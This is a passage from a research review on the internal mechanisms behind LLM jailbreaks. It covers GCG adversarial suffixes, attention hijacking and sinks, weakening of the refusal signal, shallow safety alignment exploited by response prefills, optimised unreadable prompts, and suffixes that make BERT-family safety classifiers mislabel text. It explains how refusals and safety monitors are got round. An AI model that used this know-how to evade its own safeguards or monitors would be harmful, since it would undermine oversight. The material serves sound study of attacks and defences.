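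Together, the experiments give good evidence of where the effect occurs. The suffix needs the template tokens to work, and copying these tokens' activations from a successful attack can be enough to produce compliance. The experiments don't establish why. The copied activations might contain less of the request, as this view holds, less of the refusal signal for some unrelated reason, or something from the string that promotes compliance.

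### How the model can still answer the request

A successful attack produces an answer on the topic of the request, and GCG searches for strings that make the model begin its response by repeating the request. The string therefore cannot remove the request's influence completely. Proponents of the hijacking view have to explain how the string weakens that influence enough to prevent a refusal, but not so much that the model cannot answer.

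A model could still get information about the request in several ways. If the string draws attention away from the request in one head, other heads can still attend to it, and a model may use different heads to build a refusal and to identify the topic. The answer tokens can also attend to the request directly, even if the template tokens attend to it very little. And because an adversarial suffix comes after the request, its tokens can attend to the request and pass information about it to the template tokens.

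Because of that last path, "hijacking" may not fully describe what the suffix does. A template token that gets nearly all its information from the suffix might still receive a version of the request indirectly, through the suffix. Measurements of each position's contribution would attribute all of that information to the suffix.

### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured hijacking with a score based on the attention output, because attention weights don't reflect the vectors that a head moves.

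At a given template token and layer, the attention output $Y$ is a sum of contributions from the different parts of the prompt. If $Y_S$ is the contribution from part $S$, which could be the request or the string, the dominance score of that part is

$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{Y \cdot Y}$$

The numerator measures how much of the contribution points in the direction of the total output, and the denominator makes the scores of all the parts add up to one.

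If a string contributes $(2, 2)$, a request contributes $(1, 0)$, and the prompt contains nothing else, the total is $(3, 2)$. The total's dot product with itself is $9 + 4 = 13$. The string's dot product with the total is $2 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 = 10$, and the request's is $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 2 = 3$. Dividing each by 13 gives the string a score of 10/13, or about 0.77, and the request a score of 3/13, or about 0.23.

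A score can also be negative. If the request contributed $(-1, 0)$ instead, the total would be $(1, 2)$, the string would score 6/5 and the request would score −1/5. The request's contribution would then oppose the combined output, and the string's score would exceed one to offset the request's negative score.

Any suffix takes some share of the attention output, but GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of the five other kinds compared. The difference appeared mainly in the middle and upper layers, where a model has already combined the prompt's words into a representation of what the user wants. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that suffixes effective on more requests tend to hijack attention more strongly, and that damping this effect at least halved the attack's success.

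The dominance score addresses the objection that attention weight is not the same as contribution, but it does not measure how the contribution affects refusal. A string can supply most of the output without removing any of the refusal signal. For example, suppose that the refusal direction is $(0, 1)$, the string contributes $(5, 0)$ and the request contributes $(0, 2)$. The string's dominance score is 25/29, or 0.86, but the output still has 2 units along the refusal direction, all of them from the request.

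Even then, the string might weaken the signal's effect. Models usually rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each component uses it. When a string adds a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction, the rescaling shrinks everything, including the part along the refusal direction. This is one way the cosine with the refusal direction could matter even when the projection stays the same. Neither the dominance score nor the knockout distinguishes this effect from an actual loss of the signal, so connecting hijacking to refusal requires measuring the string's contribution along the refusal direction.

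### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

Research on attention sinks makes that connection. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens. It is usually the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks in models of many sizes, including small ones, and on all sorts of input. Sinks appear during a model's initial training, before any safety training.

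Their explanation starts from the rule that attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. If it puts the weight on a token whose transformed vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention that lacked this rule, attention sinks did not emerge.

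Attention weights can be misleading, even with an ordinary sink. Suppose a sink receives 90% of a head's weight and has a transformed vector of length 0.1, while one word of the request receives the other 10% and has a transformed vector of length 5. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the head's output, and the word contributes one of length 0.5. Most of the output therefore comes from the request, although the weights alone would suggest that it comes from the sink.

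But an attention sink could help a jailbreak even if its own vectors add almost nothing to the output. It could crowd out the request by taking most of the attention weight, so that a word in the request contributes far less than it otherwise would.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that the tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming sinks. This is plausible for unreadable text. Sinks can form on punctuation and chat markers as well as on the first token. Weaker sinks can also appear in the middle layers, on tokens anywhere in the text that carry little meaning.

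At each layer, the output of these suffix sinks changes the residual stream's component along the refusal direction, and the changes add up to a lower alignment with that direction. No single layer needs to make a large difference. If the request added 1 unit of refusal signal at each of five layers, and the sinks removed 0.8 at each, the signal would end at 1 instead of 5.

The study tested the mechanism by changing the sinks' influence. Amplifying it raised attack success by up to 276%, and attenuating it reduced success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so the largest increase would raise a 20% success rate to about 75%, and the largest decrease would lower a 50% rate to 8%. Both figures are maximums, and the typical change may be much smaller.

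Strengthening the sinks gives more informative evidence than weakening them. Weakening almost any important part of a string might break an attack, even if that part did not divert attention. It is harder to explain why strengthening the sinks would make an attack work better if they did not contribute to it.

The sink mechanism combines the attention and refusal-signal views as two stages of one process. First, the string's tokens attract attention from later tokens, and the attention heads move the string's output into the residual stream. This output then lowers the refusal signal until the model begins its response by agreeing to the request. Arditi and colleagues had observed both stages in one small model, and the sink study reports the link between them across several models and methods for producing suffixes.

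If this is right, evidence for one view does not count against the other. Restoring the refusal signal should then stop an attack even while the string still draws attention away from the request. The restoration test by Yu and colleagues supports this prediction, although they did not measure attention.

### Less of the request or a push against refusal

Under the combined account, the string can lower a head's output along the refusal direction either by taking attention weight away from the request or by adding vectors of its own that point against that direction.

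In the earlier example, the head's output along the refusal direction fell from 1.83 to 0.18 because the request received less attention. If the two string tokens also each contributed −1 along that direction at full attention, their 90% share would add about −0.90 and bring the head's total to −0.72. Crowding out can only bring the request's contribution closer to zero, so a clearly negative contribution from the string requires string tokens that themselves point against the refusal direction.

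Knockout undoes both effects. It would raise this head's output by 2.55 units, 1.65 from the request regaining its attention weight and 0.90 from the loss of the opposing push. An experimenter could separate the two effects by setting the string's transformed vectors to zero while leaving the attention weights unchanged. The request would still have only 9% of the weight, so if the attack still worked, crowding out would be enough to explain its success.

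Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, instead worked out what each token contributes to each attention head. They tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with a mixture of attacks, including GCG and several methods that produce readable text. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attack attempts yielded 378 such pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

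Their starting point was the refusal direction in a middle layer, layer 14 in Llama 2 and layer 12 in Llama 3. They then traced it backwards to find out which earlier heads feed it. The trace relies on a simple identity. If a head transforms an input $x$ with a matrix $W$, the projection of the result onto a direction $r$ is

$$(Wx) \cdot r = x \cdot (W^{T} r)$$

so $W^{T} r$ is the direction in the head's input that the head turns into refusal signal. Repeating this layer by layer gives every earlier head its own direction, and the head's output along it measures how much the head adds to the later refusal signal.

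Yin and colleagues compared the distributions of these measurements for harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful attacks. They first kept the heads whose distributions for harmful and harmless requests shared less than half of their area, which means that these heads reliably respond to harm. Among these, they looked for heads whose distributions shifted by a similar margin under attack.

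The attacks lowered the contribution to refusal from one group of heads, concentrated in the early layers. The contribution from another group, in the middle layers, stayed high or rose. A string that drew attention away from the request in every head would have weakened both groups, so the diversion seems to affect only particular heads. This would also help to explain how a model can answer a request that some of its heads barely attend to.

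Yin and colleagues divided each head's output among the tokens it came from. The attack's tokens contributed negatively in the early heads, working against refusal, and positively in the middle-layer group, working towards it. The negative contributions are evidence of a push against refusal, because crowding out alone would not produce them.

Yin and colleagues also intervened on the early heads without any attack. Suppressing eight of them raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0% to more than 95%, and suppressing more brought it to 99.5%. Weakening a few heads is evidently enough for a jailbreak, but they add that real attacks may also use other pathways.

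This evidence has limits when applied to adversarial strings. The attack samples mixed GCG suffixes with readable jailbreaks, so an average over all of them could reflect mainly the readable ones. The backward trace follows attention heads and leaves out the feed-forward blocks. It also places the damage in early layers, whereas the unusual dominance of GCG suffixes in Gemma 2 2B appears mainly in the middle and upper layers. The difference could come from the models, the attacks or the measurements. The measurements could matter because a head can contribute indirectly to the refusal signal many layers before the final template tokens get most of their input from the suffix.

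The string probably both crowds out the request and adds a push of its own. The shift in attention from the request to the suffix fits crowding out, and the negative contributions in the Llama models and the output of the suffix sinks point to the additional push. Nobody has yet shown how much a typical GCG attack depends on each effect.

### Other jailbreaks and other positions

*Attention Slipping* (2025) extends the attention view beyond unreadable strings by treating a jailbreak as text placed around an unsafe request, whether a role-play or an adversarial suffix. In its account, the model's attention slips away from the request as the attack takes effect. Two existing defences worked better the more they restored attention to the request, although neither was designed to act on attention.

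If the same thing happens in role-plays, hijacking may be a common feature of jailbreaks, and GCG suffixes may be an extreme case of it. But such a broad claim is harder to test, because added text can take attention from the request without causing a jailbreak. A role-play can run to hundreds of tokens, and in the worked example forty ordinary tokens cut the request's share to 21%. A harmless story as long as a role-play would also take attention from the request, yet the model would often still refuse a dangerous question wrapped in one. The dominance comparison in Gemma 2 2B is more informative because it is between GCG suffixes and other suffixes.

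However, that comparison and most of the detailed evidence on which path the suffix uses come from one small model. With 2 billion parameters, it has fewer heads and layers than a large model and may have fewer backup components. Even if some hijacking occurs in a larger model, the same kind of string could have a weaker or differently distributed effect there.

Adversarial prefixes are a more direct challenge to this view. Eddoubi and colleagues found that when the adversarial string comes before the request, the attack still works even though attention stays mostly on the request. They call it "myopic" to treat attention as the measure of which tokens matter. If these attacks succeed without drawing attention away from the request, then adversarial strings in general don't need to do so to work, though the view may still describe suffixes well.

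The prefix result does not rule out an indirect effect, because a prefix can alter the request's vectors before the final template tokens attend to them. Strong attention to the request would then carry some of the prefix's influence, just as strong attention to a suffix can carry some of the request's.

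## The view that safety training governs only the first words of the answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answer, which might explain why adversarial strings succeed. On this account, the model learns to open with a phrase such as "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows. If something makes it open with "Sure" instead, it continues much as it would have before safety training. The paper calls this *shallow safety alignment*. ICLR (2025), a major machine-learning conference, gave it one of three Outstanding Paper awards.

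This view is compatible with a suppressed refusal signal and with attention hijacking, since a string could change the opening through either one. But it adds the claim that whatever produces an affirmative opening also produces the rest of the answer, so the string is no longer needed once the model has said "Sure".

### What a refusal opening does to an untrained model

Qi and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 7B Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

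They then took the base versions of both models, which have had no safety training, and prefilled the answers with refusal phrases. These are the shares of harmful answers:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's answer with a few words of refusal makes it look almost as safe as a safety-trained model. In ordinary text, people who begin by declining rarely go on to help, and the base model has already learned this pattern. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it only to begin with a refusal.

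### Comparing trained and base models token by token

To find out whether real training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 requests with a harmful answer, which they got from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fed the same answer to a trained model and its base version and compared the two models' predictions at every token. If $p_k(v)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to token $v$ at position $k$, and $q_k(v)$ is the base model's, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

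$$D_k = \sum_v p_k(v) \ln \frac{p_k(v)}{q_k(v)}$$

It is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as they diverge.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at each position, one that continues the harmful answer and one that turns towards refusal. In this invented example, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at the first position, and the trained model gives them 0.01 and 0.99, so the divergence is about 2.2. Thirty tokens into the harmful answer, the base model gives them 0.95 and 0.05, and the trained model gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The divergence is then 0.02, about a hundred times smaller.

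The real models showed this general pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than over later ones in both the Llama and Gemma pairs. Some of the early difference may have little to do with safety, because the same fine-tuning also teaches a model to start its answers like an assistant, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues provides stronger causal evidence, because protecting the first few tokens of the answer during fine-tuning preserved most of the refusal behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on a small set of harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose only to 4.6% when they added a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five answer tokens close to the original ones and constrained later tokens much more weakly. In Gemma, the rate after fine-tuning was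 81.6% without the penalty and 1.9% with it.

They also explain why safety training would govern only the first words of the answer. People who write example answers for training don't write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. When training instead rewards or penalises the model's own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

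More recent measurements suggest that safety training affects more than the first words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer, averaged over 200 answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with a standard preference-training method and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. The model trained with the curriculum also withstood prefills better. Suppression further into the answer was therefore weak but present under standard training, and its depth depends on the training method.

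### An adversarial string as an indirect prefill

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.9 before training, and the rest has a probability of 0.8 given that token, the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. Shallow training might cut the first probability to 0.01 and leave the second unchanged, which lowers the probability of the whole answer to 0.008. The model then looks very safe in ordinary tests because it produces the harmful answer 90 times less often. But if someone supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.8.

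A response prefill supplies that token, while a GCG string raises the first factor. Qi and colleagues therefore treat adversarial suffixes as indirect prefills.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested prefilling by giving safety-trained models the opening tokens of a harmful answer. Without a prefill, the models almost never produced harmful content. Llama 2 7B Chat did so in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

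The size of the jump supports the view, but the figures level off. An affirmative opening makes compliance much more likely but does not guarantee it. Even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place, the model did not go on to give harmful content in 43% of cases.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, found that models are much more vulnerable when an attacker fixes the opening of the output than when an attacker adds a suffix to the input. This would be expected if the opening matters most, because a prefill guarantees the opening while a suffix only makes it more likely. The result doesn't rule out other effects of the suffix.

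### Training a model to recover

If an adversarial string is only an indirect prefill, a model that can recover from a prefill should also withstand the string. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then switched abruptly to a refusal. They tested the model before and after this training against prefills, GCG, and a method that uses no adversarial text but varies the token sampling settings until the model happens to start without refusing. AdvBench, in the last row, is the set of harmful requests released with the GCG paper.

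| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

All the attacks became less effective, so GCG seems to exploit shallow training in part. But the success of prefills fell by more than 90%, while the success of GCG fell by only about half on one test set and 71% on the other. GCG apparently also relies on something that the training didn't fix.

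The gap could also arise because a search against the retrained model can adapt to it, while a prefill taken from a fixed answer stays the same. The comparison therefore gives reason to suspect that adversarial strings do more than produce a compliant opening, but a proper test has to supply that opening and check whether the string still has an effect.

### A decision made in the template tokens

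The model computes the first word of its answer at the last template token, so training that mainly changes this word may also concentrate the refusal decision at that token. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed that models deciding whether to refuse a request rely too heavily on the information about it collected at the final template tokens. They studied six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

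They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens. For each attention head, they summed the last template token's attention weights over the request and, separately, over the template. In some heads, attention moved from the request to the template when the request was harmful.

The last token can also attend less to a plain harmful request with no adversarial string, which complicates the attention view. In that case, the attention goes to template tokens that already contain information from the request, so the model can still refuse. Hijacking therefore depends on where the attention goes instead.

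Leong and colleagues then patched activations from the run on the harmless request into the run on the paired harmful request, at either the request's tokens or the template tokens. Patching the template tokens made the model much more likely to begin by complying.

This shows where the model decides whether to refuse, but it is weak evidence that deciding there is a flaw. Every model computes its first word in the template region, so even one with very robust refusals would show a large effect. Two other findings bear more directly on jailbreaks: intervening only in the template region made models comply with unaltered harmful requests, and common attacks disturbed the harmfulness information that probes could read from that region.

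*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar result for readable attacks. The researchers compared how the model internally represents the difference between harmful and benign requests with and without role-play. When a role-play turned a refusal into compliance, the similarity was 0.75 to 0.80 in the later layers at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the assistant's turn. When the model still refused, the similarity at the start of the turn was 0.26 to 0.30. The drop between the two positions fits the idea that attacks interfere near the template, although the researchers do not claim to have found the mechanism that causes it.

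Template tokens can also reveal a safety assessment deep inside an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally start the assistant's turn into the middle of a partly written answer. Probes separated harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly at these tokens than at the last word of the answer, and the separation became clearer as the answer got longer. Inserting even one of these tokens worked far better than inserting a line break.

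The model therefore still has usable information about harm long after its opening words, though it may not act on it. Safety training may be "shallow" in the sense that it tied refusal to a particular place in the chat format, so that the model rarely refuses later.

### Continuing the text against refusing

A prefilled model can either continue the text it has apparently begun or break off and refuse. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a contest between the tendency to continue text, which comes from initial training, and the refusals that safety training adds.

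The paper compares two placements of the same affirmative words. Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B usually refused the harmful request when the words came at the end of the user's message. Attack success rose substantially when the words came after the user's turn, at the start of the model's answer. The paper calls the added words a suffix, but in the second placement they are a response prefill, and they did not come from a search.

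Deng and colleagues used activation patching to shortlist ten influential attention heads in each model, and then set the output of each head to zero. If this raised attack success, they called it a safety head. If attack success fell, they called it a continuation head. They also silenced random heads for comparison. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rates with the prefill in place were:

| Heads silenced | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
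|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Three continuation heads | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Three random heads | 15.6% | 25.0% | 56.0%–58.0% |

(The range in the last cell covers runs with one, two or three random heads silenced.)

The prefill alone succeeded on about 83 of AdvBench's 520 requests. Silencing the safety heads raised this to about 177, and silencing the continuation heads lowered it to about 58. These effects are sizeable for three of the model's 1,024 heads, and silencing random heads had almost no effect.

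These heads explain only a modest part of the jailbreak. Removing the three continuation heads reduced the number of successful attacks by about 30%, so other parts of the model must produce most of the tendency to continue or take over when these heads are removed. Without its three safety heads, the model still refused about two-thirds of the AdvBench requests, even though its answer had already begun with agreement.

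The direction of the changes is also weaker evidence than it looks. Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by whether silencing them raised or lowered attack success, so the groups were bound to differ somewhat in this way. The new information is the size of the combined effect and its consistency across three test sets.

Amplifying the heads had larger effects. Scaling three continuation heads to five times their normal output raised success on AdvBench to 64.2%, and scaling three safety heads by the same factor lowered it to 4.4%. This shows that the heads can control the behaviour, but not that they are its main cause at normal strength.

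The safety heads also seem to do different jobs in the two models. Deng and colleagues had each model only classify requests as harmful or harmless. In Llama 2, removing the safety heads' contribution lowered the share of harmful requests correctly identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen 2.5, removing it made no difference, and the heads appear to govern refusal itself. An explanation based on a simple contest between continuing and refusing does not capture this difference.

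Deng and colleagues show that a model can resist an affirmative opening, as Llama 2 did 84% of the time on AdvBench. They stopped each answer after 32 tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have refused later. They leave adversarial suffixes to future work.

### When the opening is already supplied

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether adversarial strings do anything beyond producing the opening words of the answer. They prefilled Gemma 2 2B's answers with an affirmative phrase and added either a GCG suffix or a meaningless run of punctuation to the request. Many of the GCG suffixes raised the success rate, which they should not have done if their only effect were to produce the phrase.

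Both sets of answers began with the same words, so the extra successes must come from some other effect of the suffix. This is a serious problem for the idea that an adversarial string is just an indirect prefill.

In their original attention knockout, blocking the path from the suffix to the final template tokens also stopped the model from opening with "Sure", and the attacks might have failed for that reason alone. When they repeated the knockout with the affirmative phrase already in place, the same block still defeated more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes, and it was more effective than blocking any other path from the suffix. In a separate check, they applied the block and forced the answer to begin with an affirmative token such as "Sure", and nearly all the attacks still failed.

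The knockout result is still ambiguous, because the knockout also returns attention to the request. The comparison with punctuation avoids this problem because it blocks nothing, but it relies mainly on one small model, and the size of the benefit varies between suffixes.

The two results are consistent if the template tokens still influence the answer after it has begun. Every answer token can attend to them, including those that come after a prefill. If the template tokens carry a strong refusal signal, the model may break off after "Sure" and refuse, but it is more likely to continue if the suffix has weakened that signal. This would also explain why some failed GCG attacks produce an agreement followed immediately by a refusal. In those cases, the suffix would have changed the opening without weakening the signal enough.

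The patching experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues also suggests that the important changes happen early. Copying activations at the first few answer tokens as well as the template tokens made failed attacks succeed only slightly more often than copying them at the template tokens alone, and including later answer tokens added little. They present this as support for shallow alignment, and it does support the idea that the start of the answer is decisive. But the template tokens come before the answer, and they affect more than the choice of its first word.

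### A weaker claim about the opening

The evidence supports a weaker version of the view. Safety training changes a model's predictions most at the start of the answer, so an affirmative opening is a useful target for attackers. The rest of the answer still has some protection, since Llama 2 often recovered from long harmful prefills, and developers can train a model to recover much more often.

An adversarial string can therefore both make the affirmative opening more likely and make the model less likely to refuse after it. The prefill experiments separate these effects but don't show what share of ordinary GCG successes depends on each. For most suffixes, fewer than 40% of the prefilled attacks still succeeded when the suffix could no longer reach the template tokens. In those successful attacks, the opening was enough, perhaps with some help from the suffix's other paths. The rest also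 needed whatever the suffix had passed to the template tokens, which the shallow-training view doesn't explain.

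## The view that the string carries content the model reads

Whatever an adversarial suffix passes to the final template tokens has to come from the suffix's own tokens. The suffix could be noise that disrupts the model's processing, or it could carry content that the model can read but people cannot, by activating internal features that ordinary text also activates.

If the string works through its content, replacing a token with one of similar meaning should weaken the attack less than replacing it with an unrelated one, and readable text that activates the same features should have a similar effect. If the string works only because its tokens attract attention, their meaning should not matter.

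### Why unfamiliar text is not enough

Gibberish might succeed because safety training, which mostly uses readable requests, never covered it. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for nonsense prompts that make models produce chosen texts, and found it no harder to get harmful texts than harmless ones. They take this as a sign that alignment does not extend to input so unlike ordinary language.

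Arditi and colleagues used random suffixes as a control, though, and found that they didn't have the same effect. The choice of tokens therefore matters, either because of what the model reads in them or because of how much attention they attract.

### Unreadable stand-ins for ordinary prompts

Researchers have mostly used harmless prompts to test whether unreadable strings carry content, which lets them compare an unreadable string with a readable one that has the same effect. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) generated 100 answers to an ordinary prompt, then used GCG to search for another prompt that made those answers as likely as possible, which they call an "evil twin".

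The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" kept the words "aerate soil" and surrounded them with fragments of other words. It reproduced the original prompt's behaviour better than GPT-4's readable guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a KL divergence from the original of 3.7, compared with 19.4 for the guess. An unreadable prompt can evidently specify a task quite precisely, although the words it kept make this less surprising.

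The fragments affect the output too. When Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with a placeholder for an unknown word, the output generally changed more for twins than for natural prompts. The effect of shuffling the tokens depended on the model. In the Pythia models, twins were less sensitive to token order than natural prompts in nearly every pair. Vicuna showed no clear difference, and in Mistral the twins were more sensitive in about three-quarters of pairs.

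A placeholder is a harsh test because it is an unusual token and may itself disrupt the prompt. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used ordinary tokens as replacements. They searched for ten-token prompts that made a model produce an exact continuation, mainly in Pythia 6.9B, and repeated the main experiments on five other models.

They first deleted tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same. About 73% of the prompts could lose at least one of their ten tokens, and those prompts lost 2.6 on average. Digits, punctuation, code and similar fragments made up 47% of the deleted tokens but 24% of those that remained. Many of the deleted tokens were probably there only because the search has to fill a fixed number of slots. The last token could almost never be removed, and it usually formed a natural-looking pair with the first word of the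 continuation.

They then tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each remaining one. Most replacements changed the continuation badly, but 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left it intact. Some of these tokens were fillers with many unrelated substitutes. Others had only a few, and these tended to be related in meaning, as the content view predicts. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland".

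In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed a continuation about the largest city in Arizona into one about the largest city in Canada. This is hard to explain unless the model was reading the name. But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time. The same was true of the original token 48% of the time, so the tendency is modest.

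Shuffling all the tokens almost destroyed the effect. On BLEU, a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the new continuations scored 0.03 against the originals, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. The effect therefore depends on the order of the tokens as well as which tokens are present. This is compatible with the earlier Pythia result because that study compared the overall distribution of outputs, while this one looked for the same words.

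Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same tests on natural prompts. On average, they could delete 61% of a prompt's tokens without changing the continuation, and shuffling the remaining tokens lowered BLEU to 0.02. The unreadable prompts therefore seem to exploit how models process language in general.

### A different route to the same output

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), who had all worked on evil twins, extended the analysis to 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They removed tokens one at a time and found that a single token, often a punctuation mark, usually had far more influence than the rest. Natural prompts followed a similar pattern, but the optimised prompts used tokens that were rarer in the training data. The paper suggests that some of these tokens may be undertrained, as glitch tokens are, and so give the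 search a stronger signal to follow.

Models process optimised prompts differently from natural ones. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found deep differences at every stage and proposed that models have by chance developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. In the 2025 study, simple classifiers could tell the two kinds of prompt apart using only a few activations.

Two further results count against reading this as evidence for noise. In most layers, setting the distinguishing activations to zero did not hurt the optimised prompts much more than the natural ones. The researchers also compared the predictions each layer would make if it were the last. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions for an optimised prompt and its natural counterpart started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. A model can therefore process a string unusually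 and still produce the same output as it would for ordinary text.

### Scrambled passages that models can still use

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract facts from unreadable text. They shuffled the words of a passage, inserted special characters, then optimised the text until two models could translate it back into the original. They gave the optimised text to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about it in plain English.

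Some passages described invented entities, so the models could not answer from memory. Others were simple maths problems, which require more than picking out a keyword. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models.

| Passage | Invented entities | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised unreadable text | 80% | 54% |

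The shuffled version is a useful control because it contains the words of the original. The optimised text did much better than the shuffled version, so it must convey something beyond the words themselves, perhaps which words belong together. The ability to read this text doesn't depend on chat training. Given eight worked examples in plain English, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B solved 38% and 42% of the unreadable maths problems.

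Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time and measured how far the model's final vector moved, to see which tokens mattered. In Llama 3 8B, tokens from the original passage generally mattered more than the others. They also found that the model's representation of the unreadable text became more like that of the original as the model processed the question, and concluded that the question helps the model put the words in order. This evidence is weaker because the two inputs also share more words by that point.

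The "unnatural language" in this work is heavily scrambled English. Performance was much worse when the researchers excluded the original words from the search. Their results show that models tolerate a lot of noise around familiar words, but not that models have a private language made of unfamiliar ones.

### What a jailbreak suffix would need to convey

An evil twin replaces the whole prompt, so it has to convey what the prompt is about. In a GCG attack, the prompt already contains the request in plain English, and the suffix only has to get the model to answer it. The suffix could do this by conveying something like an instruction to agree, but it might not need to convey anything. Experiments on harmless prompts therefore show that a string can carry content, but they don't establish whether jailbreak suffixes depend on such content.

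Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) address the question more directly in *Unleashing the Unseen*, although they did not prune or shuffle tokens. They found that a suffix that makes a model answer in a particular style can also weaken its refusals, depending on the style. On Llama 2 7B, two such suffixes imposed their styles on answers to harmless requests about equally often, but only one undermined refusal. Both suffixes clearly conveyed their styles to the model, so conveying content is not enough for a jailbreak.

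The difference may lie in how strongly each suffix shapes the model's final vector. Zhao and colleagues compared the final vector for the combined request and suffix with the vectors for each alone. With the ineffective style, the combined vector had a correlation of 0.95 with the vector for the request alone. With the effective style, it was closer to the vector for the suffix alone, with a correlation of 0.78. The researchers optimised these suffixes directly as vectors, not as text, so actual strings may behave differently.

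Some suffixes optimised on harmful answers also changed the style of harmless answers, for instance by making them repetitive. Others had no effect that the researchers could recognise. They note that these suffixes may contain no such feature, or may contain one that people don't notice.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for content that adversarial suffixes share in the model's internal activations. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to list the features that each suffix activates most strongly, then compared pairs of lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index averaged 0.36 between adversarial suffixes and 0.09 between adversarial suffixes and random text. With ten features per list, two suffixes would share about five, while a suffix and a random text would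 share one or two.

Separate searches therefore tend to arrive at similar features, and the overlap was higher within a model family than between families. This is hard to explain if the strings are arbitrary noise. But the shared features might represent something mundane, such as fragments of code, or be features of tokens that attract attention. The overlap also doesn't show that the features cause the jailbreak.

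### A two-stage circuit in safety classifiers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* tests for causes, but in safety classifiers rather than chat models. A safety classifier labels a text, for example as safe or unsafe. It doesn't write an answer, so it can't refuse, and a GCG suffix succeeds by making it give the wrong label.

The study covered four classifiers from the BERT family of language models, which process text without generating it. The researchers used activation patching and attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of a patch from the model's gradients. They found the same circuit in all four classifiers. The adversarial signal first forms in the early feed-forward blocks at the suffix's positions, and attention then carries it to positions outside the suffix.

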